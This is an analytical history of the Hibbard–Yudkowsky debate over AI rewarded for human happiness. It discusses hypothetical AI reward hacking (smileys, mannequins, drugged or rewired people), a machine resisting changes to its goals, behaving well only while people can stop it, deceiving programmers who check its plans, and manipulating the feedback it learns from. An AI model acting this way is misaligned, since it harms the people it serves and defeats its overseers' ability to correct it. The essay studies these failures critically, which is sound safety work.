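Yudkowsky's argument may still not apply to Hibbard's machine, because the argument depends on what the rewards have taught the machine to value. Suppose a machine has learned to cheer up a lonely man by telling him one joke a day. It predicts that he will tire of jokes after a year, and that its rewards will teach it to take him for walks instead. If the machine has come to value telling jokes for its own sake, it should delete its reward system now, so that it tells 3,650 jokes over ten years instead of 365. If it values the man's happiness and tells jokes only as a means to it, it should keep the system, because otherwise he will be happy for one year and bored for nine.

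The next day Hibbard described a machine of the second kind. It would predict how any change to itself would affect its values and refuse changes that harmed them, so it would be "locked into serving human happiness". He denied that reinforcement learning was an optional module, arguing that a brain that cannot predict the universe perfectly always has more to learn. He suggested asking any sane mother whether she would modify her brain so that she no longer loved her children. His reply meets the objection because the machine's goal is fixed, not because the machine has a simulation model.

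A machine's resistance to changing its goals also protects a mistaken goal. A mother would refuse the operation just as firmly if the hospital had sent her home with someone else's baby.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had used the same principle to reassure people about wireheading, in which a machine tampers with its own indicator of success. Hibbard's machine could do this by rewriting its classifier to report that everyone is happy. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that judges the future by its present goals would foresee that tampering would produce an enormous score but leave those goals unmet, and would think "Uh oh" instead of "Oh boy!" To make mistaken goals correctable, he wanted the machine to treat its goals as uncertain guesses about something outside itself. It could then see a correction as an improvement, much as people can when they take a moral argument seriously.

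But such a machine would have to distinguish a correction from a corruption. In May 2003 Hibbard pointed out that the institute had no rigorous standards for the words it relied on here, such as "valid" and "mistaken". Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the theory was "confessedly incomplete". In June 2006 he told Hibbard that, offhand, he could think of no positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory. Yudkowsky had identified a real difficulty, but neither man had a solution.

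### Getting what one wants

In the same December message, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people had goals beyond happiness, or if happiness turned out not to be what Hibbard really wanted. Yudkowsky's best guess was that good consists of people getting what they want, however they define it, but he said he might be wrong. Hibbard answered, "Getting what I want makes me happy."

Getting what one wants usually does bring happiness, but only if the person finds out, and a false belief can make someone just as happy. Suppose a woman's son has gone abroad and stopped writing, and she wants him to be safe. A machine could search for him, which might take years and end badly. It could also forge letters from him, which would make her happy as soon as the first one arrived. In his reply, Hibbard reasons from getting what one wants to being happy, but his machine would start from happiness and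 look for the easiest way to produce it.

Yudkowsky also asked how the design would recover from philosophical errors by its programmers. Hibbard called this a major issue for any design and referred him to the book's sections "Failures" and "Mental Illness". Hibbard thought the real danger would come when a machine knew billions of people well enough to dominate any public debate, and he wanted people to approach that point slowly and carefully.

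That is sensible advice for avoiding an error, but it doesn't explain how to recover from one. By Hibbard's account, a machine past that point would resist any change that harmed its values, even the mistaken ones. He later hoped that people could correct machines by being unhappy with them, but this would not help the woman with the forged letters, who would be happy.

### Mannequins and a silent failure

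Yudkowsky raised the mannequin objection on 29 May 2003, in response to Hibbard's draft regulation of the same day, which required experts in human behavior to train the happiness classifier. He wrote that a euphoria drug, which he called "euphoride", would satisfy a reward based on this classifier, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The drug would make real people happy in the wrong way, but there might be no people left if the machine made mannequins instead.

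Yudkowsky also expected the machine to seem to work at first. A machine that couldn't yet build mannequins would make people happy because it had no better way to earn reward. One that could build them but expected to lose a fight with people would have a reason to wait. Hibbard's draft included the option of placing inspectors in the design teams of licensed private projects. If the inspectors judged the machine by its behavior, they would find nothing wrong in the first case, and in the second they would see good behavior that the machine had chosen partly because people could still stop it.

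More training would not necessarily reveal the fault. In June 2006 Yudkowsky explained to Hibbard that teachers cannot correct a young machine's response to things it does not yet have the power to make. By then he had replaced the mannequins in his example with tiny smiley faces, and the new example started a longer dispute.

Making mannequins could raise the machine's reward more easily than making people happy. Suppose the classifier gives a mannequin with a fixed grin the highest score, 10, while real people average 7. If the machine makes 99 mannequins for every person and averages all the scores, its reward rises from 7 to 9.97. Reaching 9.97 without mannequins would require making nearly everyone on Earth almost perfectly happy. Hibbard warned against averaging in 2001 but suggested it himself in 2006. Adding up the scores instead would reward mannequins even more. The calculation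 assumes that the classifier counts mannequins as people, an assumption Hibbard later disputed.

On 30 May Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was describing a tight loop of stimulus and response, which had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, would learn to connect happiness with family and freedom, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction, much as a baby's liking for milk grows into love for its mother. He said that he valued the sound of happiness in his own wife's voice, yet it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

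### Does the baby outgrow the milk?

Hibbard's reply relies on the machine knowing that the mannequins are not people. An accurate model of the world would include that fact, but it would also include the fact that the classifier gives the mannequins a 10, and the machine's reward depends on that score. A more intelligent machine would be surer of both facts, and if it acts to increase its reward, it will build the mannequins.

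Hibbard's reply could still work if the things the machine learned to associate with happiness replaced its original reward. Durant Schoon, the list member who wanted machines to understand why their values were good, had raised this two weeks earlier, when he asked Hibbard to explain why simple values would grow into richer ones, and why they would grow in the right way. Hibbard answered that this growth "is the same as the creation of subgoals" in the Singularity Institute's analysis.

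Taken literally, that answer invalidates the reply about mannequins. The machine would pursue a subgoal only for what it leads to, so it would give up on family and freedom once mannequins became available.

A real child's attachment to his mother can outlast the rewards that started it. A grown man may visit his mother in a nursing home long after he needs anything from her, even when she no longer recognizes him. Similarly, evolution favored people who had many children, yet many of their descendants use birth control. If Hibbard's machine developed as the man did, it might come to care about families and friendships for their own sake and have no interest in mannequins.

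But the design's main attraction was that engineers could determine the machine's motive by choosing its reward, and they could no longer do so. The reward would only start a process whose result depended on the learning method and the machine's experience. Yudkowsky had argued in December that human morality comes from particular evolutionary pressures, in groups whose members argued about one another's motives. He thought reinforcement alone would not produce the complexity of human morality, so designers would have to transfer it to a machine. Hibbard replied that human morality grows out of emotions and social life and that machines would develop their own morality through contact with people, but he gave no reason why it would resemble ours.

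The self-modification objection would also apply again to a machine whose attachments had replaced its reward. Like the machine that loves telling jokes, it would have a reason to delete its reward system before new rewards changed what it cared about. Hibbard's answer in May requires the machine to outgrow its original value, which his answer in December rules out.

Hibbard's example of his wife has the same problem. If the sound of happiness in her voice were all he valued, a tape recording would satisfy him. He would refuse the recording because he loved her. In June 2006 Yudkowsky made a complaint about another of Hibbard's predictions that also applies here. He said Hibbard was putting himself in the machine's place and using his own brain to guess what it would do.

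Hibbard's stronger reply was that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any value grounded in what a machine senses. A machine that checks its success with a camera can pass that check by putting the right thing in front of the camera. Hibbard thought the objection therefore proved too much, because every value needs some grounding. Yudkowsky partly agreed. Earlier that month he had written that a finished theory of friendly AI would have to be stated entirely in terms of physical things, sensory information and computations, but he had no such theory. He also told Hibbard that if he were drafting regulations, he would ban the reinforcement design, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that a ban would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

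Hibbard returned to the objection in his 2005 paper, where he called the mannequins "smiling dolls". He said it was absurd to assume that people could recognize humans and human happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine could. But a machine that can tell people from dolls perfectly can still build dolls if it gets reward for them.

### From drugs to life satisfaction

Schoon had also raised the drug objection before Yudkowsky did. On 14 May 2003 he warned that a machine that followed its values literally might invade people with microscopic "bliss-bots" that altered their brain chemistry. Hibbard answered that brain chemicals bring short-term but not long-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this.

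That may be true of the drugs people have now, but a superintelligence could presumably invent better ones. Suppose a man's happiness is 7 out of 10 every month without drugs. One drug raises it to 10 for a month, then it falls to 3 permanently. A better drug keeps it at 10 for the rest of his life. The table shows the total a machine would predict for each case if it added up his monthly scores.

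| Choice | After one month | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 7 | 4,200 |
| Drug that wears off | 10 | 1,807 |
| Drug that never wears off | 10 | 6,000 |

Looking further ahead makes the machine reject the first drug, as Hibbard expected, but it also gives the machine a much stronger reason to use the second.

In 2005 Hibbard changed what the machine should value to "long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, the idea that people find happiness through some purpose beyond their own pleasure, not by chasing immediate pleasure. Hibbard attributed the pleasure-seekers' failure to giving too much weight to short-term rewards and misunderstanding what would make them happy in the long run. He wanted machines to avoid both mistakes by using accurate simulation models and giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

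Hibbard also cited a review by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, which distinguishes hedonic well-being, or pleasure, from eudaimonic well-being, or flourishing, which includes having a purpose and using one's abilities. The distinction was useful for Hibbard because a drugged person could have plenty of pleasure without flourishing, but he barely used it. He wrote that the psychologists were all looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction, although many of them count satisfaction as hedonic. Because life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their own life, a machine could change it without making that life better.

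In June 2006 Robin Lee Powell, another member of the SL4 list, made almost this objection. Hibbard had just posted his six conditions for a fair test of his ideas, including that the machine should understand what produces long-term happiness in each person. Powell replied that a machine could meet the conditions by finding people's pleasure centers and leaving them switched on. Hibbard pointed to his 2005 paper. Powell read every paragraph containing the word "happiness" and found nothing that addressed the problem. Hibbard insisted that the paper discussed the difference between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being, but those words appear in the paper only in the title of Ryan and Deci's review. Powell added that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

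Hibbard had a good answer about pleasure centers. Most people would not consider someone in permanent ecstasy to be satisfied with life, because they look for signs like activity, love and meaningful work, and he expected the machine to make the same judgment. The answer works less well for satisfaction centers. Suppose a man has a dull job and a cold marriage, and the machine stimulates his brain so that both seem fulfilling. He works hard, enjoys talking to his wife and tells everyone that life is good. He now shows most of the signs Hibbard listed, although the machine has not found him a better job or repaired his marriage.

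Hibbard asked why a machine that understood people would do something to them that they clearly did not want. Powell answered that people care about what others say they want, while Hibbard's machine would care only about what makes people happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. But a man might object once, before the machine alters his brain, and then report that he is satisfied for the next 50 years. If the machine adds up his satisfaction, his brief unhappiness before the change will hardly count. To respect his refusal, the machine would have to value something besides his satisfaction. Hibbard said he was open to giving machines other motives, but he thought concern for other people's happiness drove the most moral parts of himself and others.

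In May 2003 Hibbard had argued that human aspirations are insatiable, so making people happy could occupy a mind of unlimited intelligence. Powell's objection suggests that the machine might reduce its workload by changing people. In 2012 Hibbard admitted that his design would lead a machine to modify people to be easier to satisfy.

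## The dispute over smiley faces, from 2006 on

In early June 2006 Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists for comments on a draft chapter about the risks of artificial intelligence. The chapter was for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008, and Yudkowsky (2007) also put it on his website. He divided failed attempts at friendly AI into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, programmers build what they intended, but it turns out to be a bad idea. For example, they might build a machine that imposes communism because they sincerely expect communism to make people happy. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what the programmers think it does.

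Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure was the passage in Hibbard's 2001 column about hard-wiring recognized happiness. He had already objected to the idea in 2003, using mannequins as an example, but people have mostly argued about the version of his objection in the chapter.

### The network that learned the weather

Right after quoting Hibbard, Yudkowsky told a story in which the US Army wants to detect camouflaged tanks automatically. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train a neural network on half of each set and test it on the rest. It gets every photograph right. They give it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers took the tank photographs on cloudy days and the photographs of empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather.

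Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, and it almost certainly is. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions, which differ on nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The network detects clouds, shadows, the time of day or, in the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Nobody names the researchers or cites a report. The story has been traced in print to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who themselves call it a legend. *Detecting Tanks* also looks for the source, and rules out one widely used collection of images because the story appeared in print too early to have come from it.

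In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford worked on a real program to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The group was already interested in a processing step that removes absolute brightness from an image, so its program was unlikely to make the mistake in the story.

The legend may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He told Yudkowsky in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had suggested after a talk in Los Angeles that the speaker's network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin didn't say that anyone had checked, and people who repeated his suggestion could easily have turned it into a finding.

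Milder versions of the fault do occur. A program trained to recognize cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% accuracy when Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested it on another. Another program recognized horses partly by a copyright watermark on the pictures. But these programs had learned something useful, and newer networks are harder to mislead in this way. In a 2017 demonstration, covering a tank's treads in a picture affected an image classifier's result, but covering the sky did not.

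The story is also a poor match for the danger Yudkowsky went on to describe. In the story, the Pentagon discovers the fault by taking new photographs. Hibbard's engineers could likewise test their classifier on new faces, but not on things that nobody could yet build.

### Smart enough to rule the galaxy

Yudkowsky imagined a network trained to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If it did, he asked, would a superintelligence with this network hard-wired as its source of reward leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces"?

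As with the mannequins, the machine would appear to work until it had its own molecular factories and could produce smileys directly. People would frown at this, but Yudkowsky wrote in an email that Hibbard put online that the vast number of smileys would far outweigh their frowns.

On 5 June Hibbard wrote to him to complain that Yudkowsky was assuming an absurdly bad version of his idea. Hibbard said he had never proposed using networks like the army's, and had since replaced the fixed classifier with one that keeps learning. He said smileys would "certainly not" fool future classifiers, which he expected to be better than people at reading expressions. In his public reply, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face. He added that even simple neural networks could learn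 that difference.

Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to decide whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning failed to produce intelligence or that it produced unfriendly intelligence. Hibbard argued that a system that failed to become intelligent would be no threat, and that an intelligent one would not make such a stupid mistake.

The fixed classifier in Hibbard's 2001 design could be much cruder than the machine around it, which is a problem for this dilemma. A zoologist can know that house spiders are harmless and still be frightened of them, because her fear doesn't depend on her expertise. In the same way, a superintelligence could know exactly what a smiley is and still get a reward for making one. Yudkowsky's version of this point was that the AI *is* its code, so nobody gives it the code to look over and hand back if it is wrong.

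This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that the classifier would be bad. The argument stalled because Hibbard chose to leave the learning method open. Yudkowsky complained that someone who names no algorithm can always reply that his algorithm won't have the problem. Hibbard called it unfair to refute him with an algorithm he had never endorsed. Both complaints are reasonable. Without an algorithm, Yudkowsky could not prove that the design would fail, and Hibbard could give little reason to trust it.

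### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky's best reply came on 12 June, in another email that Hibbard kept online. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person, but so could almost any program, because it only has to check whether the pixels in the two images match. To classify the images, though, the machine has to decide whether the smiley belongs with the smiling people or with everything else, and the picture doesn't contain that information.

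His example uses two sets of data. In the first, people label three human smiles "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars "minus". The machine encounters the second set, which has no labels, after it has become more advanced. This set includes two more human smiles, three smileys, galaxies and "nanofactories", which make things out of individual molecules. The table compares two rules the machine might have learned.

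| Items | Label from people | "A smiling person" | "Anything with the shape of a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles | Plus | Plus | Plus |
| 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | Minus | Minus | Minus |
| 2 new human smiles | None | Plus | Plus |
| 3 smileys | None | Minus | Plus |
| 13 new animals, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | None | Minus | Minus |

Both rules get all fifteen labelled items right, so the labels don't favor either rule. A more intelligent machine would have the same problem, since it would be studying the same fifteen items. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who wanted a weather detector could have used the army's photographs and ended up with a tank detector instead.

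Engineers could add smileys to the "minus" examples, which is roughly what Hibbard had in mind when he said that simple networks can learn the difference. That would solve the problem for smileys, but not for anything else the machine might one day build that nobody thought to include in the examples.

In *Magical Categories*, a blog post of August 2008, Yudkowsky used arithmetic to show how much the labels leave open. A smaller example than his is easier to follow. If an image is two pixels by two, and each pixel is black or white, there are 16 possible images and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules for sorting them into "plus" and "minus". If people label ten of the images, 64 of those rules still fit, and for any unlabelled image, half of the 64 put it in "plus" and half in "minus". Yudkowsky's own example was a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side, which has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible versions,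 so people could label only a tiny fraction of them. A learner therefore has to favor some rules over others before it sees any examples, and this preference is called its inductive bias.

The arithmetic proves that labels alone are not enough to identify the right rule, but not that a machine would pick the wrong one. A child who has met four dogs is in the same position, yet soon uses the word "dog" as everyone else does. Hibbard relied on this when he argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. He added that people agree almost unanimously that a tiny smiley face is not a human.

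Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to assume a machine that recognizes people and their emotions "as accurately as any human". Yudkowsky thought this wrongly implied that the right answer was in the data, and suggested "classify in the same way humans do" instead. Hibbard agreed that this wording was better.

But the new wording makes Hibbard's task harder. Children agree on which animals are dogs partly because they have similar brains, and a machine might not share their biases. The Dreyfus brothers had drawn much the same lesson from the tank legend. People also have no consensus about things they have never had to classify. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal battle. Even carefully labelled examples of living and dead ancient Greeks would not teach a machine whether switching off her life support counted as killing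 her.

### What a search does to a rare mistake

Suppose Hibbard had an accurate classifier that wrongly approved only one in a million of the things that aren't happy people. An inspector who showed it a few thousand random scenes would probably never see a mistake. But if a machine planning what to do with the world considered a billion arrangements of matter that contain no happy people, the classifier would wrongly approve about 1,000 of them. The machine would choose the arrangement with the highest score, not a random one, so the classifier's worst mistake would matter more than its average performance.

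Making the classifier more accurate helps less than one might expect. If it errs once in a billion cases, a search through a billion arrangements still has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and a search through a trillion finds about 1,000. A planner that understands the classifier may be able to find errors without searching blindly.

A machine that compares scores one at a time will choose a fake only if it scores higher than real happy people. If happy people score 10 and the best fake scores 9, the machine will choose the people. But fakes may be much smaller and take far fewer resources to make, so, as with the mannequins, a machine that adds up or averages the scores could still get a higher result by making many of them.

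Real classifiers make mistakes like this. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated random variations on images and kept whichever ones an image classifier scored highest. This produced static and wallpaper-like patterns that the network classified as particular animals or objects with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then retrained networks with these images as an extra junk category. This helped considerably with photographs, but with handwritten digits they could still find new images that fooled the retrained networks.

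Hibbard might have replied that these were primitive networks and that a superintelligence would do better. The game of Go provides some evidence against this. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into terrible blunders rather than by playing good Go. A human expert could learn the trick and win with it too. A system can apparently be superhuman in almost every position and still play foolishly in those that only a determined opponent would set up. In Hibbard's design, the machine itself would act as that opponent when it searched for a higher reward.

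*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) is more favorable to Hibbard. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. When they adjusted an image to raise the classifier's score for "dog", the result looked like a dog to people too. So the strange patterns aren't inevitable, and training can bring a machine's categories closer to ours. But the process still produces only a picture of a dog, and raising the score of an excellent smile detector in the same way would produce only a picture of a smile.

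### Shane Legg and deep abstractions

In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky also made an argument that doesn't depend on the machine making a mistake about smiles. If Hibbard conveyed exactly which facial expressions count as human smiles, a weak machine would again please its programmers, but a superintelligence, Yudkowsky wrote, would rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies.

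Shane Legg, who cofounded DeepMind two years later, discussed this with him in the comments. Legg thought happy faces were too shallow a goal for a machine. But he agreed with Hibbard on the more basic point that a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people, because it has to be good at forming deep abstractions. It might fill the world with smiling faces if that was its goal, but not by accident.

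Yudkowsky answered that more than one deep abstraction fits any example. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and something people buy and sell. A superintelligence would notice that the smile of someone with a badly burned face was unusual, but that doesn't settle whether the smile should count. Yudkowsky then used Legg's point against Hibbard, arguing that if the machine never confuses smiles with happiness and is rewarded for smiles, it will keep pursuing smiles.

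He thought the same would happen with morality. A machine with other goals would study what people approve of, because it would need to keep them from interfering. But its category of "things that win approval" would include bribes, lies and appeals to patriotism. It would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew the facts.

This objection is stronger than the one in the chapter, which depends on the classifier getting smileys wrong. Here, the outcome is a disaster even if the classifier identifies every smile correctly. The objection applies to Hibbard only if his classifier learns the signs of happiness rather than happiness itself, but the face and voice collections of the time contained little else for it to learn from.

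Yudkowsky repeated the argument in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a 2011 conference paper. He wrote that even with a million training examples, nobody could assume that the simplest rule fitting them would exclude every tiny smiley a machine might engineer. If the rule did exclude them, along with microscopic dolls, the machine would cover the galaxy with smiling human faces instead.

### Could the machine just ask?

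In 2014 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore took Hibbard's side in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He called Yudkowsky's machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and thought most people would share Hibbard's reaction to it. He argued that if a person suggested making everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains, others would consider it a sign of insanity, and he asked why the same suggestion from a machine should count as superintelligent.

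Loosemore's remedy was a part of the program, called checking code, that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Before building the first smiley, the machine would ask the programmers whether this was what they meant by happiness, and they would say no. Yudkowsky had called a check of this kind an extremely good idea in 2011, but he warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it easiest to rewire the programmers. Loosemore replied that a machine that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He thought Yudkowsky reached the bad result only by assuming, without saying so, that efficiency outranks every other instruction.

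Loosemore was right that the order of the instructions matters. A rule to ask first is different from a goal of hearing "yes". But one reader described a machine that follows the rule and still deceives the programmers. It asks permission to build microscopic machines that will increase happiness, without mentioning the smileys, and the programmers agree because this sounds wonderful. To block this, the rule would have to require an honest and complete explanation. Engineers would then have to define honesty and completeness, which is the same classification problem, though perhaps with easier categories than happiness.

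Loosemore also objected more broadly to what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought writers like Yudkowsky imagined machines that reason by rigid logic and treat their conclusions as beyond question, even when everyone around them objects. He argued that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts were vague and its reasoning fallible. He preferred designs in which huge numbers of weak constraints settle into a compromise, as he believed they do in the brain. He counted the world's roughly seven billion human brains as working examples of this design, and knew of no working example of the rigidly logical kind.

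In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a participant replies that a machine could treat its logic as fallible but not its *goal*. If its goal is to make smileys, the programmers' horror is evidence about the programmers, not evidence that smileys are the wrong thing to make. Another participant asks "Which AI?", objecting that this depends on the design. The objection is fair, because engineers could build a machine that treats its reward as a fallible clue to what people want, though the 2001 column does not describe one.

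### Knowing and caring

The dispute resumed online around the end of 2022, when networks had become much better at learning human concepts. A defender of Hibbard called the smiley-face version a superficial strawman. Hibbard had proposed learning happiness from faces, voices and body language, whereas the network in Yudkowsky's example is given only smiling and frowning faces. The defender is right about this difference, and Yudkowsky's chapter is unfair to that extent. But adding voices and posture mainly means that a machine would need more elaborate fakes, such as moving dolls with recorded laughter instead of smileys.

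The defender's more useful point was that "learning human values" can mean two things:

- Engineers train a classifier to recognize happiness *before* the machine becomes powerful, and use it as the reward.
- A powerful machine learns what people value as part of its general knowledge of the world.

Nobody in the exchange thought that knowing what people want would be enough to make a machine safe. Yudkowsky's colleagues had been saying for about ten years that a superintelligence would know what people want and not care. Hibbard's defender answered that this did not address Hibbard's proposal, which was to make the machine care from the start. The question was whether a classifier trained early could learn a good enough concept of happiness. By the end, both sides agreed that Hibbard's plan as stated would not work, but they still disagreed about why.

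One participant pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2008 post doesn't fit very well with the slogan about knowing and caring. In it, he says the real problem of friendly AI is "communication", meaning that no training data could convey the boundaries of a category like "good". That sounds like a claim about what the machine can learn. He had also mocked the idea of training a neural network to play chess on winning and losing games. DeepMind's later programs came quite close to this. One of AlphaGo's networks learned first from human games and then from winning and losing against versions of itself. Without searching ahead, it beat a respectable amateur-level Go program in 85% of games. The full program relied on search, so Yudkowsky wasn't entirely wrong, but neural networks learned far more from examples than he had led readers to expect.

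In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the language model GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as sensibly as most people, and that engineers could consult those judgments directly. He thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected this to be much harder and should admit that one part of the problem looked easier than before, though he did not say the whole problem was solved. Yudkowsky replied that getting something into a machine's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that he had always been talking about preferences.

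Hibbard has turned out to be right about the literal example. If someone asks a current language model whether a galaxy full of tiny smileys would be a galaxy full of happy people, it will answer no, though probably nobody put that case in its training data as a labelled example. A machine can learn the human consensus about ordinary categories and apply it to odd new cases. Yudkowsky's distinction still holds, because the model's answer is a classification, and giving that answer does not give the model a goal of human happiness.

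Engineers can use the answer as a reward, which would be a modern version of Hibbard's plan, but two problems remain. The first, which Hibbard's critics raised in the 2022 exchange, concerns the labels. Suppose people label 1,000 video clips and mistake 50 polite smiles for happiness. The rule "this person is happy" matches 950 of the labels, while "this person looks happy to the labellers" matches all 1,000. Training therefore favors the second rule, and a machine that pursues it will learn to make people look happy, whether or not they are.

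The second problem is search, which can fool even classifiers that understand language. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct, so that engineers can use the verdict as a reward. The judges often approved answers that consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers had noticed the weakness when a model in training stopped solving problems and began producing these openings instead. When they added similar non-answers to a judge's training data as negative examples, it became much harder to fool, at least with the kinds of tricks they had already found.

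## What Hibbard changed and withdrew, 2004 to 2012

In June 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter attacking a classifier that Hibbard had already replaced in a paper on reinforcement learning, which he presented at an AI symposium in 2004. Hibbard withdrew the new version in 2012, for a reason he considered unrelated to smiley faces.

### A classifier that keeps learning

In the 2004 paper, Hibbard accepted that engineers could train a fixed classifier, but he thought it safer for a machine to go on learning what people and their happiness look like. His new design has two sets of learning processes. The names here are not his:

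- The *recognizer* learns to identify people and to tell whether they are happy. It earns reward when the people it currently recognizes agree with its judgments.
- The *actor* learns how to behave in the world. It earns reward when people are happy by the recognizer's current standards.

If the recognizer sees a man grimacing as he lifts weights and scores him as unhappy, the actor gains by keeping him out of the gym. When the man protests that he enjoys lifting and his friends agree, the recognizer loses reward and adjusts, and the actor then leaves him alone. The 2001 classifier would have kept scoring his grimace as unhappiness.

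Hibbard changed the design because he expected the world to keep changing, especially once intelligent machines were influencing it. In 2006 he gave the example of humans who become superintelligences. A woman who moved her mind into a machine would have no face to smile with, so a classifier trained on faces might fail to recognize her. Under the new design, people who still regarded her as a person could teach the recognizer to do the same. Hibbard compared this to how people constantly update their reading of one another's expressions. In the 2008 paper, he wanted machines to keep relearning how to classify minds and emotions from "the general human consensus".

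Hibbard did not explain how to settle disagreements about who belongs to that consensus. Suppose the recognizer counts 100 minds as human, 40 of them living in machines, and the other 60 decide that nothing in a machine can be human. If the majority wins, the 40 lose their status and their say in the next decision, and nearly everyone still counted as human would then agree that excluding them was right.

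### What Hibbard took back in 2006

On 5 June 2006 Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticize his later design instead of the one from 2001. Yudkowsky wrote the next day, in an email that Hibbard put online, that he saw "no relevant difference" between the two. He asked which of the old ideas Hibbard was repudiating. He added that his own *Creating Friendly AI* would be a legitimate example of what not to do, though he would not enjoy seeing it quoted as one.

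Hibbard replied on 7 June that he repudiated the statement that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired. He still believed that reinforcement learning was critical to intelligence and that "collective long-term human happiness should be the basic reinforcement value" for a superintelligence.

Hibbard's retraction was mild. He was not sure that hard-wired recognition had to end badly, because the machine might realize that people would be happier if they could change their physical form and still count as human. It might then modify itself or build a better replacement, in which case engineers might as well build in the learning from the start. This prediction is doubtful, because a fixed classifier would register people's delight at the news that they could change form, but might not register the happiness of anyone who no longer had a face or a voice.

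On 12 June, Yudkowsky argued that the new design had the old problem, because a machine that can mistake tiny smileys for happiness can also mistake tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" for agreement. Hibbard answered by appealing to human consensus, as he had about the smileys. He also wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. He thought his newer ideas were more likely to produce a friendly machine, and that "more likely" was the best anyone could offer, since he did not believe permanent friendliness could be proved.

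When people disagree with the recognizer, they change what it will reward in future, whereas their disapproval doesn't change a fixed classifier. Yudkowsky was too quick to see no difference between the two. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes this as an advantage of keeping a person involved, because the person can correct a bad reward when the machine finds a way to exploit it. But if a machine learns its reward while also acting to increase it, it can increase that reward by influencing people's feedback.

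In Hibbard's design, the actor gains from anything that teaches the recognizer to give higher scores. For example, it could persuade people that anyone who has stopped complaining is satisfied with life. They would start agreeing with high scores for people who are resigned, the recognizer would learn the new standard, and the actor's reward would rise although nobody's life had improved.

### The error he admitted in 2012

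In September 2012 Hibbard posted a note of fewer than 300 words online about the error in his 2001 column. He wrote that the machine would maximize its reward "by modifying humans" so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He also applied this criticism to his 2004 and 2008 papers, withdrawing what he had kept in 2006.

How satisfied a woman is depends on her life and on what she needs in order to be satisfied with it. In symbols that are not Hibbard's, her satisfaction is

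s(person, life)

Hibbard wanted the machine to raise s by changing her life, but the reward depends only on the resulting number, so the machine could also earn it by changing her. Suppose people's satisfaction averages 6. The machine could raise the average only to 7 by curing diseases and ending poverty, because people soon get used to such improvements and want more. It could raise the average to 10 by altering people's brains so that they want nothing more than they already have. The table also includes an invented estimate of how people today would rate each future.

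| What the machine does | Rating by the people living in that future | Rating by people as they are today |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Improves people's lives | 7 | 7 |
| Alters people | 10 | 2 |

Hibbard's machine is rewarded for human happiness, so it alters people. Hibbard (2012) reached the same result with equations in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. He first defined a machine's goal as the average of the values that people would give to their own futures, then pointed out that the machine would be motivated to change what each person values.

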